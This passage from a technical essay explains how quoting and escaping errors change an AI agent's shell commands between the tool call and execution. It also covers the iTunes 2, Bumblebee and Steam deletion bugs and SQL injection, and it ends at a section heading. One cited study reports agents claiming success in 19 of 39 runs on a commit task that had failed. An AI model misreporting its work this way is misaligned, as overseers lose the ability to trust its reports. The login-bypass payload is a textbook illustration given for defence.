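# Quoting and escaping failures as a model of how an AI agent's intended action gets changed before it runs

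## How one command is read by several parsers

Quoting and escaping mark characters in a text so that the next program to read it treats them as data, not instructions. Mistakes in quoting and escaping cause some of the oldest kinds of software bug, and the problem has come back with AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. An agent's command is text that several programs read in turn before anything happens. If any of them misreads a quotation mark, a space or a backslash, the computer does something other than what the agent wrote.

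### The vocabulary

A *parser* is a program, or part of one, that reads text and uses fixed rules to separate instructions from data. In the command `echo "two words"`, the quotation marks are instructions to keep the enclosed text together, and the nine characters between them are data. *Quoting* marks a whole stretch of text as data by enclosing it. *Escaping* marks a single character as data, usually with a backslash in front of it. Because that backslash is an instruction, a backslash meant as data must be escaped too, which causes many quoting and escaping failures.

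The parser that matters most for agents is the *shell*, which turns a line such as `git commit` into a running program. The POSIX standard for Unix-like systems (The Open Group, 2024) lists fifteen characters that a writer must quote for the shell to treat them literally, including the space, the dollar sign, the backslash and both kinds of quotation mark. Fourteen more are special only in certain positions. Bash, the shell in most of the cases below, follows these rules and adds its own.

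A language model cannot start a shell. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model emits a structured request, other software runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The request is a *tool call*, and the software that executes it is the *harness*. In Anthropic's format, a call has an identifier, a tool name and an input object (Anthropic, *Handle tool calls*). This is a *structured tool call* because its parts are named fields rather than free prose. The fields are usually in JSON, a text format for data, but one field may hold an entire shell command as a single string, and JSON does not separate the parts of the command within that string.

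### One commit message, five hops

Git is a program for recording successive versions of files. Each recorded version is a commit, and each commit carries a message. Suppose an agent has edited a script and wants this message on the commit:

```
Replace "$HOME" with C:\new
```

To a shell, `$HOME` is a variable that holds the path of the user's home directory. Here the message only mentions `$HOME`, along with a Windows folder.

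Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, divide the way from a call to the program it starts into five *hops*. At each hop one side writes text and the next side parses it. Their five are the tool serialisation, the host wrapper, the shell parse, the process interface and the target parser. The call exactly as the model wrote it is the *emitted call*, and with every special character protected its input looks like this:

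```
{"command": "git commit -m \"Replace \\\"\\$HOME\\\" with C:\\\\new\""}
```

At the first hop a JSON parser decodes that text. The JSON standard, which Bray (2017), in *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, edited, requires a backslash before every quotation mark and every backslash inside a string. Control characters such as a line break need escaping too. The dollar sign does not. Decoding strips one layer of backslashes and leaves the shell command:

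```
git commit -m "Replace \"\$HOME\" with C:\\new"
```

If the model had left a quotation mark unescaped, the JSON string would have ended there, and a strict parser would have rejected the rest with an error. An unescaped backslash can change the text without any error, because `\n` is legal JSON for a line break. With only one backslash, the folder name becomes `C:`, a new line, and `ew`. The JSON grammar does not include `\$` as an escape, but Bray's text lets parsers accept forms outside the grammar, so one parser may reject a single backslash before the dollar sign while another accepts it.

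The second hop is the harness's wrapper, the code that takes the decoded string and gives it to a shell. *QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) inspected the source code of six public agent systems, whose wrappers differ a lot. Codex starts a shell and passes the string as one argument after the option `-c`. SWE-agent sends it into a Bash session that stays open, LangChain writes it to a shell's standard input, and Terminal-Bench types it into an interactive shell through a terminal program. AutoGen saves generated code in a temporary file and runs the file. OpenHands splits the command into separate arguments and starts the program without a shell.

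Passing the string as one argument leaves it intact. Pasting it between quotation marks in a longer command does not:

```
bash -c "git commit -m "Replace \"\$HOME\" with C:\\new""
```

A first shell now reads the whole line before a second one starts. The quotation mark that should open the commit message closes the outer string instead. The text after it, up to the first space, joins the same word, so the second shell receives `git commit -m Replace`. The remaining words become parameters that the command never uses. If there is anything to commit, Git records it under the message `Replace` and exits with success. Commands for a remote machine or a container are often pasted into a wrapper this way, and Li and colleagues chose this wrapper for their experiment.

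In an interactive Bash session, an exclamation mark can recall an earlier command. When this feature is on, double quotes do not prevent it, according to *Double Quotes* in GNU's Bash manual. A backslash before the exclamation mark does, but the backslash stays in the text. A double-quoted commit message containing the CSS keyword `!important` can therefore work with `bash -c` but fail when a harness types the same line into an interactive terminal.

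At the third hop the shell parses the command. It cuts the line into words, replaces variables such as `$HOME` with their values, splits the results at spaces that aren't inside double quotes, expands filename patterns, and finally removes the quoting marks. Within double quotes the dollar sign, the backquote and the backslash keep their special meaning, so the example has a backslash before the dollar sign. Without that backslash, on a machine whose home directory is `/home/ana`, the message would read `Replace "/home/ana" with C:\new`. If the inner quotation marks also lost their backslashes, the shell would remove them and the message would read `Replace /home/ana with C:\new`. Both commands are valid, so the shell reports no error. If the directory name contained a space, the shell would split the message in the second version into two arguments there.

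Single quotes would have spared the agent most of this escaping. Under the POSIX rules, every character between single quotes is literal, and only the single quote itself cannot appear there. The agent could have written `git commit -m 'Replace "$HOME" with C:\new'`, and only the JSON layer would have required extra backslashes. But many commit messages contain an apostrophe, which would end the quoted string early unless the agent escaped it another way.

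The fourth hop hands the result to the program. On Linux the system call for this is `execve`, and in Ubuntu's *execve* manual page the program's arguments are an array of separate strings. Printed one to a line, the *argument array* for the commit is:

```
argv[0]: git
argv[1]: commit
argv[2]: -m
argv[3]: Replace "$HOME" with C:\new
```

The quoting marks are gone because each argument is now a separate string. Nothing parses the text again, so unprotected characters are safe. Windows PowerShell 5.1, a shell that ships with Windows, instead joins the arguments into one command line, which the receiving program has to split again. Yang and colleagues give the example of `console.log("test")`, which arrives as `console.log(test)`. By the same rules, the commit message would arrive as `Replace $HOME with C:\new`, without its quotation marks.

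The program's own argument parser runs last. Git's manual defines `-m` as the option that takes the given text as the commit message, so the fourth string becomes the message whatever quotation marks or backslashes it contains. Git may still remove surplus whitespace, which an older copy of its manual describes as the default for a message that nobody is going to edit. If an earlier hop has split the message into several arguments, Git treats the stray words after the first argument as file names. Other programs parse the text further, such as a search tool that takes a regular expression, where the backslash has yet another meaning.

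Yang and colleagues sort the damage into four mechanisms, most of which occur in the example above. In *quote consumption*, a second parse removes the quotation marks, as in PowerShell's hand-over. In *re-expansion*, a receiver reinterprets text that should have stayed literal, such as `!important` in an interactive shell. An *arity change* drops or splits an argument. *Truncation* cuts the text short. For example, `cmd.exe`, the older Windows shell, ends a command at its first line break, so it would cut off any commit message with a second paragraph.

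### Counting the backslashes

The emitted call above has three backslashes before each inner quotation mark and four backslashes for each one in the message. Both numbers follow from a recurrence.

Suppose a command passes through n layers that all use the backslash as their escape character. Each layer requires every backslash to be doubled, so one literal backslash must be written as 2ⁿ backslashes. A literal quotation mark needs one new backslash at each layer, and the backslashes already in front of it must be doubled. The number of backslashes before it is therefore q(n) = 2 × q(n − 1) + 1 with q(0) = 0, which gives 2ⁿ − 1.

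| Layers (n) | To deliver one backslash, write | To deliver one double quote, write |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `\\` (2 backslashes) | `\"` (1 backslash before it) |
| 2 | `\\\\` (4) | `\\\"` (3) |
| 3 | `\\\\\\\\` (8) | `\\\\\\\"` (7) |

JSON alone is one layer. JSON plus a shell's double quotes, as in the example, makes two, and the pasted `bash -c` wrapper adds a third. A dollar sign needs a different number of backslashes because JSON gives it no special meaning. With n layers in total, JSON outermost and the rest double-quoted shell layers, it needs 2ⁿ − 2 backslashes, which is none for one layer, two for two layers, and six for three.

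Programmers ran into the two-layer case long before agents did. In *Re: just out of curiosity*, a mailing-list reply, Python's creator Guido van Rossum (1992) told a user to quadruple the backslash in a regular expression. Python's string reader and the regular-expression engine each parsed the pattern in turn, and each required the backslash to be doubled. The user's other backslashes had worked undoubled because Python leaves a backslash alone when it does not begin a known escape sequence.

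Bash has a similar leniency, and it makes the formula a safe number more than a minimum. Within double quotes, as GNU's manual specifies, Bash removes a backslash only before a dollar sign, a backquote, a double quote, another backslash or a line break. Before any other character it stays. The folder name in the example therefore behaves oddly as the number of backslashes in the JSON grows:

| Written in the JSON | Bash receives | The commit message has |
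|---|---|---|
| `C:\new` | `C:`, line break, `ew` | `C:`, line break, `ew` |
| `C:\\new` | `C:\new` | `C:\new` |
| `C:\\\new` | `C:\`, line break, `ew` | `C:ew` |
| `C:\\\\new` | `C:\\new` | `C:\new` |

Two backslashes work, three fail and four work again. In the third row, the JSON parser produces a backslash followed by a line break, which Bash treats as a line continuation, so it deletes both. Someone who saw two backslashes work and concluded that two is the rule would be wrong the next time the backslash came before a dollar sign.

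Adding more backslashes for safety doesn't help either. If the agent escapes the whole command for three parsers but only two read it, Git receives `"Replace`, with a stray quotation mark, as the commit message and treats the next three words as file names. The right number of backslashes depends on how many parsers will read the command and which ones they are, and a model usually has only the tool's description to infer this from.

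### Three faults that can look alike

Suppose the user finds the message `Replace "/home/ana" with C:\new` in the project's history. The history doesn't show whether the model or the harness caused the error. The model may have left out the backslash before the dollar sign, in which case the shell ran the command as written. Or the model may have written the backslash and the harness lost it, for instance by passing the command to the shell through a here-document (a block of multi-line text inside a script), which can strip such backslashes before the shell reads the command.

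To tell these apart, Yang and colleagues take the *intended action* to be the action that the emitted call denotes under the tool's stated rules. *Intent loss* means that a different action runs. (A later section covers their formal version and how they measured it.) If the model left out the backslash, it wrote the wrong command and there is no intent loss. If the harness dropped the backslash, a hop changed a correct command. This is a *changed call*, and it is also a *silent change* when the result returned to the agent has neither an error flag nor a parsing error.

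Misunderstanding the user is a separate fault. If the user meant a folder on another drive and the model wrote `C:\new`, the message will be wrong even if all five hops work perfectly, and no escaping rule can fix it. The definition deliberately excludes this fault because judging commands against the user's wider goal would count a damaged command and a bad guess as the same thing.

A drawback of drawing the line at the emitted call is that nobody can classify a failure from the command and its result alone, without also knowing the tool's description. Suppose a tool puts the model's command inside double quotes, and the command contains an unescaped quotation mark. This is the model's mistake if the description includes the detail about double quotes, and a changed call if it doesn't. That seems the right way to assign blame, since a model cannot escape for a parser it has no information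 about.

Yang and colleagues also tested a commit message containing quotation marks. Thirteen models each made three attempts through a harness that appended the command to a PowerShell command line. Although all thirteen wrote a correct `git commit` command, the intended message reached the commit in only 1 of the 39 runs. In 19 runs, the agent reported success on a task that had failed. Launching commands this way removes quotation marks, so these results don't indicate how often agents' commits go wrong in general.

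The old bugs in shell commands, database queries and format strings are a possible model for such failures because in each, one program writes text, and another reads it by different rules and treats a character meant as data as an instruction. This can happen to an agent's command at each of five hops, though the comparison has limits, which a later section covers.

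## Unix shell commands and argument arrays

Shell scripts were deleting people's files by mistake long before AI agents began to use the shell. Apple in 2001, a volunteer driver project in 2011 and Valve in 2015 each shipped a script that passed `rm -rf` arguments its author had not intended. The command deletes the files and folders it is given, along with everything inside them, without asking for confirmation. Understanding how the wrong arguments got there requires knowing the order in which the shell rewrites a line.

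### The order of rewriting

The previous section gave the shell's main steps in order: variable expansion, word splitting, filename expansion and quote removal. GNU's *Shell Expansions* lists a few more that Bash carries out before word splitting. Bash first expands braces, so `{a,b}` becomes two words. It then replaces tildes, variables, arithmetic and embedded commands in a single left-to-right pass.

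Suppose a folder named `old files` contains `a.o` and `b.o`, and the variable `dir` holds the folder's name. The table shows an attempt to delete both files, first with the variable unquoted and then with it quoted.

| Stage | `rm $dir/*.o` | `rm "$dir"/*.o` |
|---|---|---|
| Variable expansion | `rm`, `old files/*.o` | `rm`, `"old files"/*.o` |
| Word splitting | `rm`, `old`, `files/*.o` | no change |
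| Filename expansion | no change, since nothing matches `files/*.o` | `rm`, `"old files"/a.o`, `"old files"/b.o` |
| Quote removal | no change | `rm`, `old files/a.o`, `old files/b.o` |

Without the quotes, `rm` looks for `old` and `files/*.o` separately. If neither exists, it prints two errors and deletes nothing. If a file called `old` exists, `rm` deletes it.

The shell expands filename patterns after word splitting, so each matching name stays a single word, as GNU's *The Stages of Word Expansion* describes. A plain `rm *` therefore handles names with spaces, but a script that stores such a name in a variable and later uses the variable without quotes does not. *Risks of the space character in Unix filenames* (Spinellis, 2001) gives an example from a classic Unix textbook, where a loop compares each file matching `ch2.*` with an older copy by running `diff -b old/$i $i`. For a file named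 `ch2.figure 3.dot`, the loop sets `i` correctly, but the shell then splits both uses of the variable at the space. `diff` receives `old/ch2.figure`, `3.dot`, `ch2.figure` and `3.dot` instead of two file names, and stops with an error. Double quotes around both uses of the variable prevent this. Spinellis also searched for `$*`, a common way for a script to pass on its own arguments, which loses the boundaries between them (the safe form is `"$@"`). The search found 43 uses in a NetBSD source tree and 49 in the shell scripts of a Linux distribution. Not all of these are bugs, since many scripts never receive an argument containing a space.

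### iTunes 2

Apple released iTunes 2 for Mac OS X late on a Friday in November 2001 and withdrew the installer the next morning, according to an account by Adam Engst from that month, which 512 Pixels' *The Terrible Tale of iTunes 2* reprints. MacTech's *Apple posts iTunes 2.0.1 for Mac OS X, corrects major bug* (2001) reported the corrected version that same weekend. The installer ran a short shell script to remove any older copy of the program. Adam (2001), in *Has a Debian developer ever unintentionally wiped out user files like Apple?*, posted the lines from both versions. Version 2.0 had:

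```
if [ -e $2Applications/iTunes.app ] ; then
rm -rf $2Applications/iTunes.app 2> /dev/null
fi
```

Here `$2` is the script's second argument, the path of the disk that the user had chosen. A reader of Slashdot's *iTunes 2.0 Installer Deletes Hard Drives* (2001) gave the example of a Mac with disks named `Disk` and `Disk 1`. Mac OS X puts extra disks under `/Volumes`, so for an installation on `Disk 1` the deletion becomes:

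```
rm -rf /Volumes/Disk 1/Applications/iTunes.app
```

`rm` receives one path that covers the whole of the other disk and one that doesn't exist, but `-f` suppresses the error for the missing path. A disk name that starts with a space is even worse. With a disk called ` OS X`, the path splits right after `/Volumes/`, the folder that contains all the mounted disks.

Version 2.0.1 differs only in its quotation marks:

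```
if [ -e "$2Applications/iTunes.app" ] ; then
rm -rf "$2Applications/iTunes.app" 2> /dev/null
fi
```

The published lines don't fully explain the damage, though. In version 2.0, the test in the first line also lacks quotes, so a disk name with a space gives it one argument too many. Another Slashdot reader noticed that the test then fails with an error. In Bash, that would make the script skip the deletion. But people did lose data, and the reader who sent in the story reported losing more than 100 GB. The shell on those Macs may have handled the malformed test differently, or another part of the installer may have had the same fault. One reader thought the fault appeared twice in the script.

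Some Mac programmers worried that the fix had only moved the problem. Keller (2002), in *Translating filenames for command line?*, wondered what would happen if a disk's name itself contained quotation marks. If the name comes from a variable, those marks stay ordinary characters, because after expanding the variable the shell removes only the quotation marks that were in the original line. They would be dangerous only if some program pasted the name into the text of a command before the shell read it.

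People also disagreed about whom to blame. *Wired*, extracted in the RISKS Digest (2001), blamed the bug on a forgotten quote mark. Paul Ward objected in a later issue of the RISKS Digest (2001) that such slips are inevitable and that Apple's review process should have caught this one. Another correspondent there pointed out that Mac users had always put spaces in their disk names, while Unix documentation was written as if nobody did. Adam suspected that this had never happened to him with Debian's packages only because he kept spaces out of his own paths.

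Several programmers on Slashdot blamed the shell. `rc`, a later shell from Bell Labs, doesn't split a variable's value into words after substituting it, and neither does `zsh`, as Brian May (2001) showed in a reply in Adam's thread. Defenders answered that splitting is deliberate because the traditional shell has no other way to keep a list in a variable, so a script adds an item by appending a space and a word. That is a fair explanation of the rule, but it also means that the shell can't distinguish a list of two items from one name with a space in it, and it treats an unquoted variable as a list.

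### Bumblebee

Bumblebee was a third-party project that made Nvidia's Optimus graphics work on Linux laptops. In 2011 its installation script contained this at line 351, as Santos, in *It Happened*, records from the bug report:

```
rm -rf /usr /lib/nvidia-current/xorg/xorg
```

A programmer meant to write `/usr/lib/nvidia-current/xorg/xorg` but typed a space after `/usr`. The shell therefore passed two paths to `rm`, which deleted `/usr`, the directory that holds most of the installed programs on a Linux system. The fix was to remove the space. The user who reported the bug had to reinstall Linux.

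The space was in the line from the start, so the shell split the path in two when it first divided the line into tokens, with no variable or expansion involved. Martin Juhl, who ran the project, wrote in *The /usr bug* (2011) that the line was added at the end of May and affected no more than a handful of people. ShellCheck, a program that looks for mistakes in shell scripts, now uses the line as the example for a warning. According to its *SC2114*, the program warns about any `rm` command that would delete a system directory.

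### Steam with an empty variable

In January 2015 a user of Steam, Valve's game store, moved its folder to another drive and left a link in the old place. Steam crashed and reinstalled itself. Afterwards the user found that everything they owned on the computer was gone, including a 3 TB backup drive, as the bug report in Virtual Curiosities' *It Happened* relates. Other users traced the deletion to two lines of the script that starts Steam:

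```
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

The first line finds the script's folder. `$0` is the name used to start the script, and `${0%/*}` removes the last slash and everything after it, which normally leaves the folder. The script changes to that folder and prints its full path. If it can't change to that folder, `&&` prevents the printing, so `STEAMROOT` becomes an empty string and the script continues.

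The deletion is for resetting Steam and, according to bit-tech's *Steam for Linux hit by file-deletion bug* (2015), was supposed to clear Steam's data folder. When the variable is empty, `"$STEAMROOT/"*` becomes `"/"*`. The shell then expands the pattern into a list of everything at the top of the file system (`/bin`, `/boot`, `/dev` and so on). Permissions stop an ordinary user's command from deleting the system's own files, but it can still delete the user's files, including those on attached drives.

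GamingOnLinux's *Steam has a rather silly bug and it can remove your files* (2015) noted that a comment above the deletion reads "Scary!" So the programmer had seen some danger in the line, and had also quoted the variable correctly, but quotes only keep a value in one piece and can't supply a missing one.

It is less certain how `STEAMROOT` became empty. If the script's name is given as `steam.sh`, with no slash, Bash leaves it unchanged when expanding `${0%/*}`. `cd` then fails because `steam.sh` is a file, which leaves the variable empty. Virtual Curiosities suggests that the expansion itself gives an empty string, which is incorrect. The `cd` failure could explain a second case. Hackaday's *How A Steam Bug Once Deleted All Of Someone’s User Data* (2024) mentions a user who lost files after starting the script directly to debug it. It doesn't obviously explain the case of the moved folder.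 In GamesBeat's *Valve’s looking into file-erasing Steam bug on Linux*, Valve said that only a handful of users had reported the problem and that it had not managed to reproduce it, but was adding checks anyway.

A reader of GamingOnLinux found the new check in Steam's test version within days:

```
if [ "$STEAMROOT" != "" ]; then
        rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
fi
```

Linux Today's *Linux Is Safe Again, Valve Fixes Steam Bug* (2015) reported the fix on 20 January. The check rejects only one bad value, so the script would still delete everything if `STEAMROOT` were `/`. Other readers wanted it to confirm that the path is a directory, which would still allow `/`, or that it has at least three parts and contains the word "steam", which would rule `/` out.

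Some common safeguards would not have caught this bug. Bash can stop a script that uses an unset variable, but `STEAMROOT` was set to an empty string. Writing `${STEAMROOT:?}` would have caught that. By default, GNU `rm` won't delete `/`, but as another GamingOnLinux reader pointed out, `rm` never received `/`. The shell had already replaced the pattern with the folders inside `/`.

### Starting a program without a shell

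A Unix program can start another one in two main ways. In C, the function `system()` takes one string and hands it to a new shell, `/bin/sh -c`. The `exec` functions take the arguments one by one and involve no shell:

```
system("rm -rf /Volumes/Disk 1/Applications/iTunes.app");
execlp("rm", "rm", "-rf",
       "/Volumes/Disk 1/Applications/iTunes.app", (char *) NULL);
```

The first call repeats the iTunes bug, while the second keeps the disk's name inside a single string. `rm` appears twice because the first names the program to find and the second becomes `argv[0]`. The `exec` functions with an `l` in their name take the arguments as a list in the call, and those with a `v` take an array. Those with a `p` search the usual folders for the program. An `exec` function replaces the program that calls it, so a program that wants to keep running first makes a copy of itself and lets the copy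 call `exec`.

Python's `subprocess` module offers the same choice:

```
subprocess.run("rm -rf " + path, shell=True)
subprocess.run(["rm", "-rf", path])
```

On Unix, Python's `subprocess` module passes a command string to `/bin/sh` when `shell=True` is set. Without `shell=True`, it passes a list to the program as its argument array. If a list is used with `shell=True`, the shell runs only the first item as a command and treats the others as its own parameters, so `["rm", "notes.txt"]` runs `rm` with no arguments.

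An argument array needs no escaping because the boundaries between arguments are not characters that an argument can contain. Each string ends with a zero byte, and the system doesn't allow a zero byte inside one. Spaces, quotation marks, dollar signs and line breaks all go through unchanged. (Windows hands a program one string instead, and a later section takes up what follows from that.)

Running a command from an argument array without a shell also means losing the shell's other features. `$HOME` stays as five literal characters, `*` refers only to a file named `*`, and redirection doesn't work. If someone converted the iTunes line to an array by splitting it at the spaces, `rm` would receive `2>` and `/dev/null` as two more files to delete. In Python, the list must contain only the real arguments, and `stderr=subprocess.DEVNULL` discards the error messages.

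### Would an array have prevented the three deletions?

Within two months of the iTunes failure, Mac programmers were arguing about whether passing a list of arguments would have prevented it. Scott Anguish, whom Keller quotes, thought that launching the script with NSTask, Apple's interface for starting a program from such a list, would have caused the same problem as `system()`. Another programmer disagreed, in a reply preserved in Srstka (2002), *Translating filenames for command line?*, and gave an example in which `/Volumes/Harddisk 1/Applications/iTunes.app` is a single item in the list for `rm`.

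Both were right, but about different programs. If the installer had used an array to start the script, the disk's path would have arrived in `$2` intact, but the script would still have split it because `$2` was unquoted. Starting `rm` itself with an array would have prevented the split, because no shell would have processed the path. An array protects an argument only as far as the next program, so it has to be used to start the program that acts on the argument. If an agent's harness inserted a path from a model into the line Apple wrote, a space in a correct path would change the call, however carefully the harness had started its own script.

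In the Bumblebee case, an argument array would have protected `/usr` if the author had typed the mistaken path as one item. `rm` would have looked for a folder called `/usr ` with a trailing space, found none, and printed no error because of `-f`, leaving the old driver files in place. But if a program builds the array by splitting a command string, as the agent system OpenHands does, the stray space produces the same two paths as in the shell.

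An argument array would not have fixed the Steam bug. A literal translation, with `STEAMROOT + "/*"` as one item, would be harmless but would not delete Steam's files either, because nothing expands the star. To make the reset work, a programmer would have to list the folder's contents in code and pass each name to `rm`. With an empty `STEAMROOT`, that code would list `/`, and the array would pass `/bin`, `/home` and `/media` to `rm` unchanged. Deleting the whole folder instead of its contents would have been safer, because `rm` would then have received `/` and refused to delete it.

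A way of finding the folder that can't return an empty path would have helped Steam. Keller proposed something similar for iTunes, in which the installer would look up the installed application through Mac OS X and delete what the lookup returned. The lookup returns either a reference to the application or an error, and the installer stops if there is an error. This protects against a missing value but not a wrong one. For example, Steam's Windows uninstaller deleted the folder that Steam was in. GamingOnLinux quotes a warning to users who had installed Steam directly into `C:\Program Files\`, which also held their other programs.

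### What the array leaves open

An argument array fixes where each argument begins and ends, but not how the receiving program interprets it. Most Unix programs treat an argument that begins with a dash as an option. One GamingOnLinux reader used this to protect important folders by putting an empty file called `-i` in each. If anyone runs `rm -rf *` in one of those folders, the shell includes `-i` among the file names, and `rm` treats it as the option to ask before deleting. The file would not have stopped the Steam command, because every name in that command began with a slash and `rm` would have treated `/-i` as a path.

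A file named `-r` makes `rm *` delete folders as well as files, because `rm` parses the filename as an option. Quoting the name doesn't help, because the shell removes the quotation marks before `rm` starts. Passing the arguments as an array doesn't help either, because `rm` still receives the dash.

Most programs treat a bare `--` as the end of the options, so `["rm", "--", name]` deletes a file even if its name begins with a dash. The caller can also write `./-r`, which refers to the same file as `-r` but doesn't start with a dash. However, some programs don't recognise `--`, and a search term or Git branch name can't take `./` in front. Sometimes an option solves the problem. For example, `grep -e` takes the next argument as the search pattern even if it begins with a dash, much as `git commit -m` takes the next argument as the message.

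Some programs receive an argument array and then lose the boundaries between its elements. The Wooledge wiki, a reference on shell scripting, describes a script that receives file names as separate arguments, joins them with spaces in a single variable, and prints the files with `cat $files`. The script fails on any name that contains a space, even if the caller quoted every name correctly.

`ssh`, which runs commands on a remote machine, does something similar by design. Take this call:

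```
subprocess.run(["ssh", "server", "rm", "-rf", "/srv/old files"])
```

No local shell is involved, and `ssh` receives the path `/srv/old files` as one argument. It then joins everything after the machine's name with spaces and sends the single string `rm -rf /srv/old files`. A shell on the server parses that string, so the remote `rm` receives `/srv/old` and `files` as separate paths. The call looks as safe as any other argument array because nothing in it shows that a remote shell will parse the command. In QuoteBench, Li and colleagues replayed model-written commands over `ssh`, and a later section gives the results.

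The caller has to quote the path for the remote shell so that `rm` receives it as one argument. Python's `shlex.join` turns the argument list for `rm` into the string `rm -rf '/srv/old files'`, which the caller can pass to `ssh` as a single argument. This works if the server's shell follows the POSIX quoting rules, and the caller has to know that it does.

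## SQL injection and parameterised queries

Like `ssh` in the last example, a program that queries a database often sends one string to another program, whose parser determines where each value begins and ends. The string is in SQL, the query language of most databases, which puts text values between single quotes. In *SQL injection*, the database interprets part of a value as instructions because the program pasted the value into the query's text.

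### A login form

The usual textbook example is a login form. The version in Su and Wassermann, in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications*, a paper from 2006, builds its query roughly like this:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE name='" + name
      + "' AND password='" + pass + "'";
```

If the database returns a row, the visitor is logged in. A visitor called O'Brian accidentally breaks the query, because the apostrophe ends the text value after the `O`. The database then finds a stray word, `Brian`, and rejects the query with a syntax error.

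Someone who knows how the program builds the query can avoid the error. With `badguy` as the name and `' OR 'a'='a` as the password, the database receives:

```
SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE name='badguy' AND password='' OR 'a'='a'
```

The first quotation mark in the password closes the value the program opened, and the program's own closing mark completes the last `'a'`. SQL evaluates `AND` before `OR`, so the condition is true if the name and password match or if `'a'` equals `'a'`. The second alternative is true for every row, so the visitor gets in without the correct password. The password has added a third comparison, which is enough by itself, to a condition the programmer wrote to require both a matching name and a matching password.

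### The 1998 article

People usually cite *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (rain.forest.puppy, 1998), an article in the hacker magazine *Phrack*, as the first description of SQL injection. It covers a range of holes in Windows web servers, most of them previously unpublished, and doesn't yet use the term SQL injection, but describes "piggybacking" commands onto a query. Microsoft SQL Server 6.5 accepted several statements in one string without separators, so a visitor whose input ended up in a query could add a second statement. The rest of the original query would normally have caused a syntax error, but two hyphens start a comment in SQL, and the server ignored whatever followed them. A colleague of the author had reported this to Microsoft, which replied that it was not a problem.

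Microsoft had two ways of putting database results on a web page at the time. ASP pages pasted the visitor's input into the query unchanged. IDC pages first doubled each single quotation mark, and SQL reads the pair as one literal quotation mark. That protected text, but rain.forest.puppy pointed out that numbers in SQL have no quotation marks around them, so a visitor could add instructions after a number without typing one. The article advised programmers to double the quotation marks in text and to check that numbers contain only digits. Its preferred solution was to call procedures stored in the database and pass the input to them as parameters.

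A few months later, *NT ODBC Remote Compromise*, by Astley and Rain Forest Puppy, described a further parsing step. Microsoft's Jet engine, which runs Access databases, let people embed Visual Basic code in text expressions, and that code could run Windows commands.

The advice is almost 28 years old, but SQL injection is still common. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, ranks types of software flaw every year. Its newest list, the *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), puts SQL injection second, up from third, and its shell counterpart, operating-system command injection, ninth. The ranking draws on a dataset of 39,080 vulnerability records. For each type, the list also gives the number of flaws in a government catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. That number is 4 for SQL injection and 20 for command injection, so SQL injection seems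 to rank high more because people often find it than because attackers are often known to use it.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that keeps this catalogue, reviewed it in August 2026. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) reports that injection was among the recurring avoidable errors, and that 41.5% of the catalogue's entries belonged to types that have been in MITRE's list nearly every year since 2019. ITPro's *FBI and CISA say it’s time to delete SQL injection flaws for good* covers an earlier alert in which the two agencies blamed developers' inattention. It also quotes a commenter who blames SQL itself, because the language hardly separates instructions from data. SQL's design better explains why the problem has lasted so long, since joining strings is the most obvious way to build a query and works in every test whose values contain no quotation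 marks.

### Escaping the value, or fixing the structure first

Escaping keeps the single string and rewrites the value. For O'Brian it works like this:

1. The program passes `O'Brian` to an escaping function.
2. The function doubles the quotation mark and returns `O''Brian`.
3. The program pastes the result between quotation marks, giving `name='O''Brian'`.
4. The database's parser reads the doubled mark as one literal character and recovers the name `O'Brian`.

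A *prepared statement* does away with the pasting. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, the steps are:

1. The program sends the query with numbered placeholders where the values will go: `SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE name = $1 AND password = $2`.
2. The database parses this text. It now has a condition with two comparisons joined by `AND`, and each comparison has an empty place for a value.
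3. The program sends the two values in a separate message, where each value comes after a count of its bytes.
4. The database puts the values into the empty places and runs the query.

In a *parameterised query*, the database parses the query before it receives any values, so no character in a value can change the query's structure. If the password is `' OR 'a'='a`, the database looks for an account whose password is that eleven-character string, and finds none. The FBI and CISA recommended parameterised queries in their alert. As with the argument array in the previous section, nothing inside a value can move its boundaries, though PostgreSQL finds those boundaries by counting bytes.

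The order of the steps matters more than which function the program calls. If a programmer pastes the name into the query text and then prepares the statement, the database parses the name as part of the query, and the statement is as vulnerable as before. A stored procedure that takes its parameters correctly has the same weakness if it then joins them into the text of a new query.

### Why escaping kept failing

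The right way to escape a value depends on how another program will read it, and that depends first on where in the query the value goes. Su and Wassermann give the example of an online shop whose page looks up a customer's stored credit cards by name and card type. The programmer doubled the quotation marks in both inputs. But the card type was a numeric column with no quotation marks around the value, so a visitor who added a condition after the number could see every card number in the database. Rain.forest.puppy had described the same gap in IDC pages seven years earlier. Banning quotation marks from the input doesn't close the gap either, and it rejects names such as O'Brian.

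Databases also disagree about what a backslash means. With their default settings, two of the most popular ones read the same text as follows:

| Text in the query | MySQL | PostgreSQL |
|---|---|---|
| `'O''Brian'` | `O'Brian` | `O'Brian` |
| `'O\'Brian'` | `O'Brian` | `O\`, then a syntax error |
| `'C:\new'` | `C:`, line break, `ew` | `C:\new` |

A function that escapes quotation marks with a backslash works by default in MySQL but not in PostgreSQL. A setting in each database can reverse this, so a function written for the right database can still be wrong for a particular server.

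Escaping also lasts for only one parse. The database stores `O'Brian` without the doubled quote. If another program later reads the name and pastes it into a new query, that program has to escape it again. Programmers often forget, because data from their own database looks trustworthy. Su and Wassermann mention *second-order* attacks, in which someone stores a harmful value so that a later query will include it.

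Character encoding is the hardest part to match. Shift JIS, an older encoding for Japanese, stores many characters as two bytes, and in some of them the second byte is the same as the one for a backslash. One of these is 表, the last character of 代表, the ordinary word for "representative". Suppose a user enters that word, and a program escapes backslashes byte by byte before sending it to a database that uses backslash escapes and reads text as Shift JIS. The program treats the second byte of 表 as a backslash and doubles it. The database reads the original two bytes as 表 and the extra one as a real backslash, which escapes the closing quotation mark. The value then runs on into the rest of the query.

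PostgreSQL's command-line client, `psql`, had a related bug in how it handled file names. When cleaning up a path, it treated the second byte of some multibyte characters as a backslash and then could not open the file. PostgreSQL's *Release 17.3* (2025) fixed this.

### A flaw in PostgreSQL's own quoting functions

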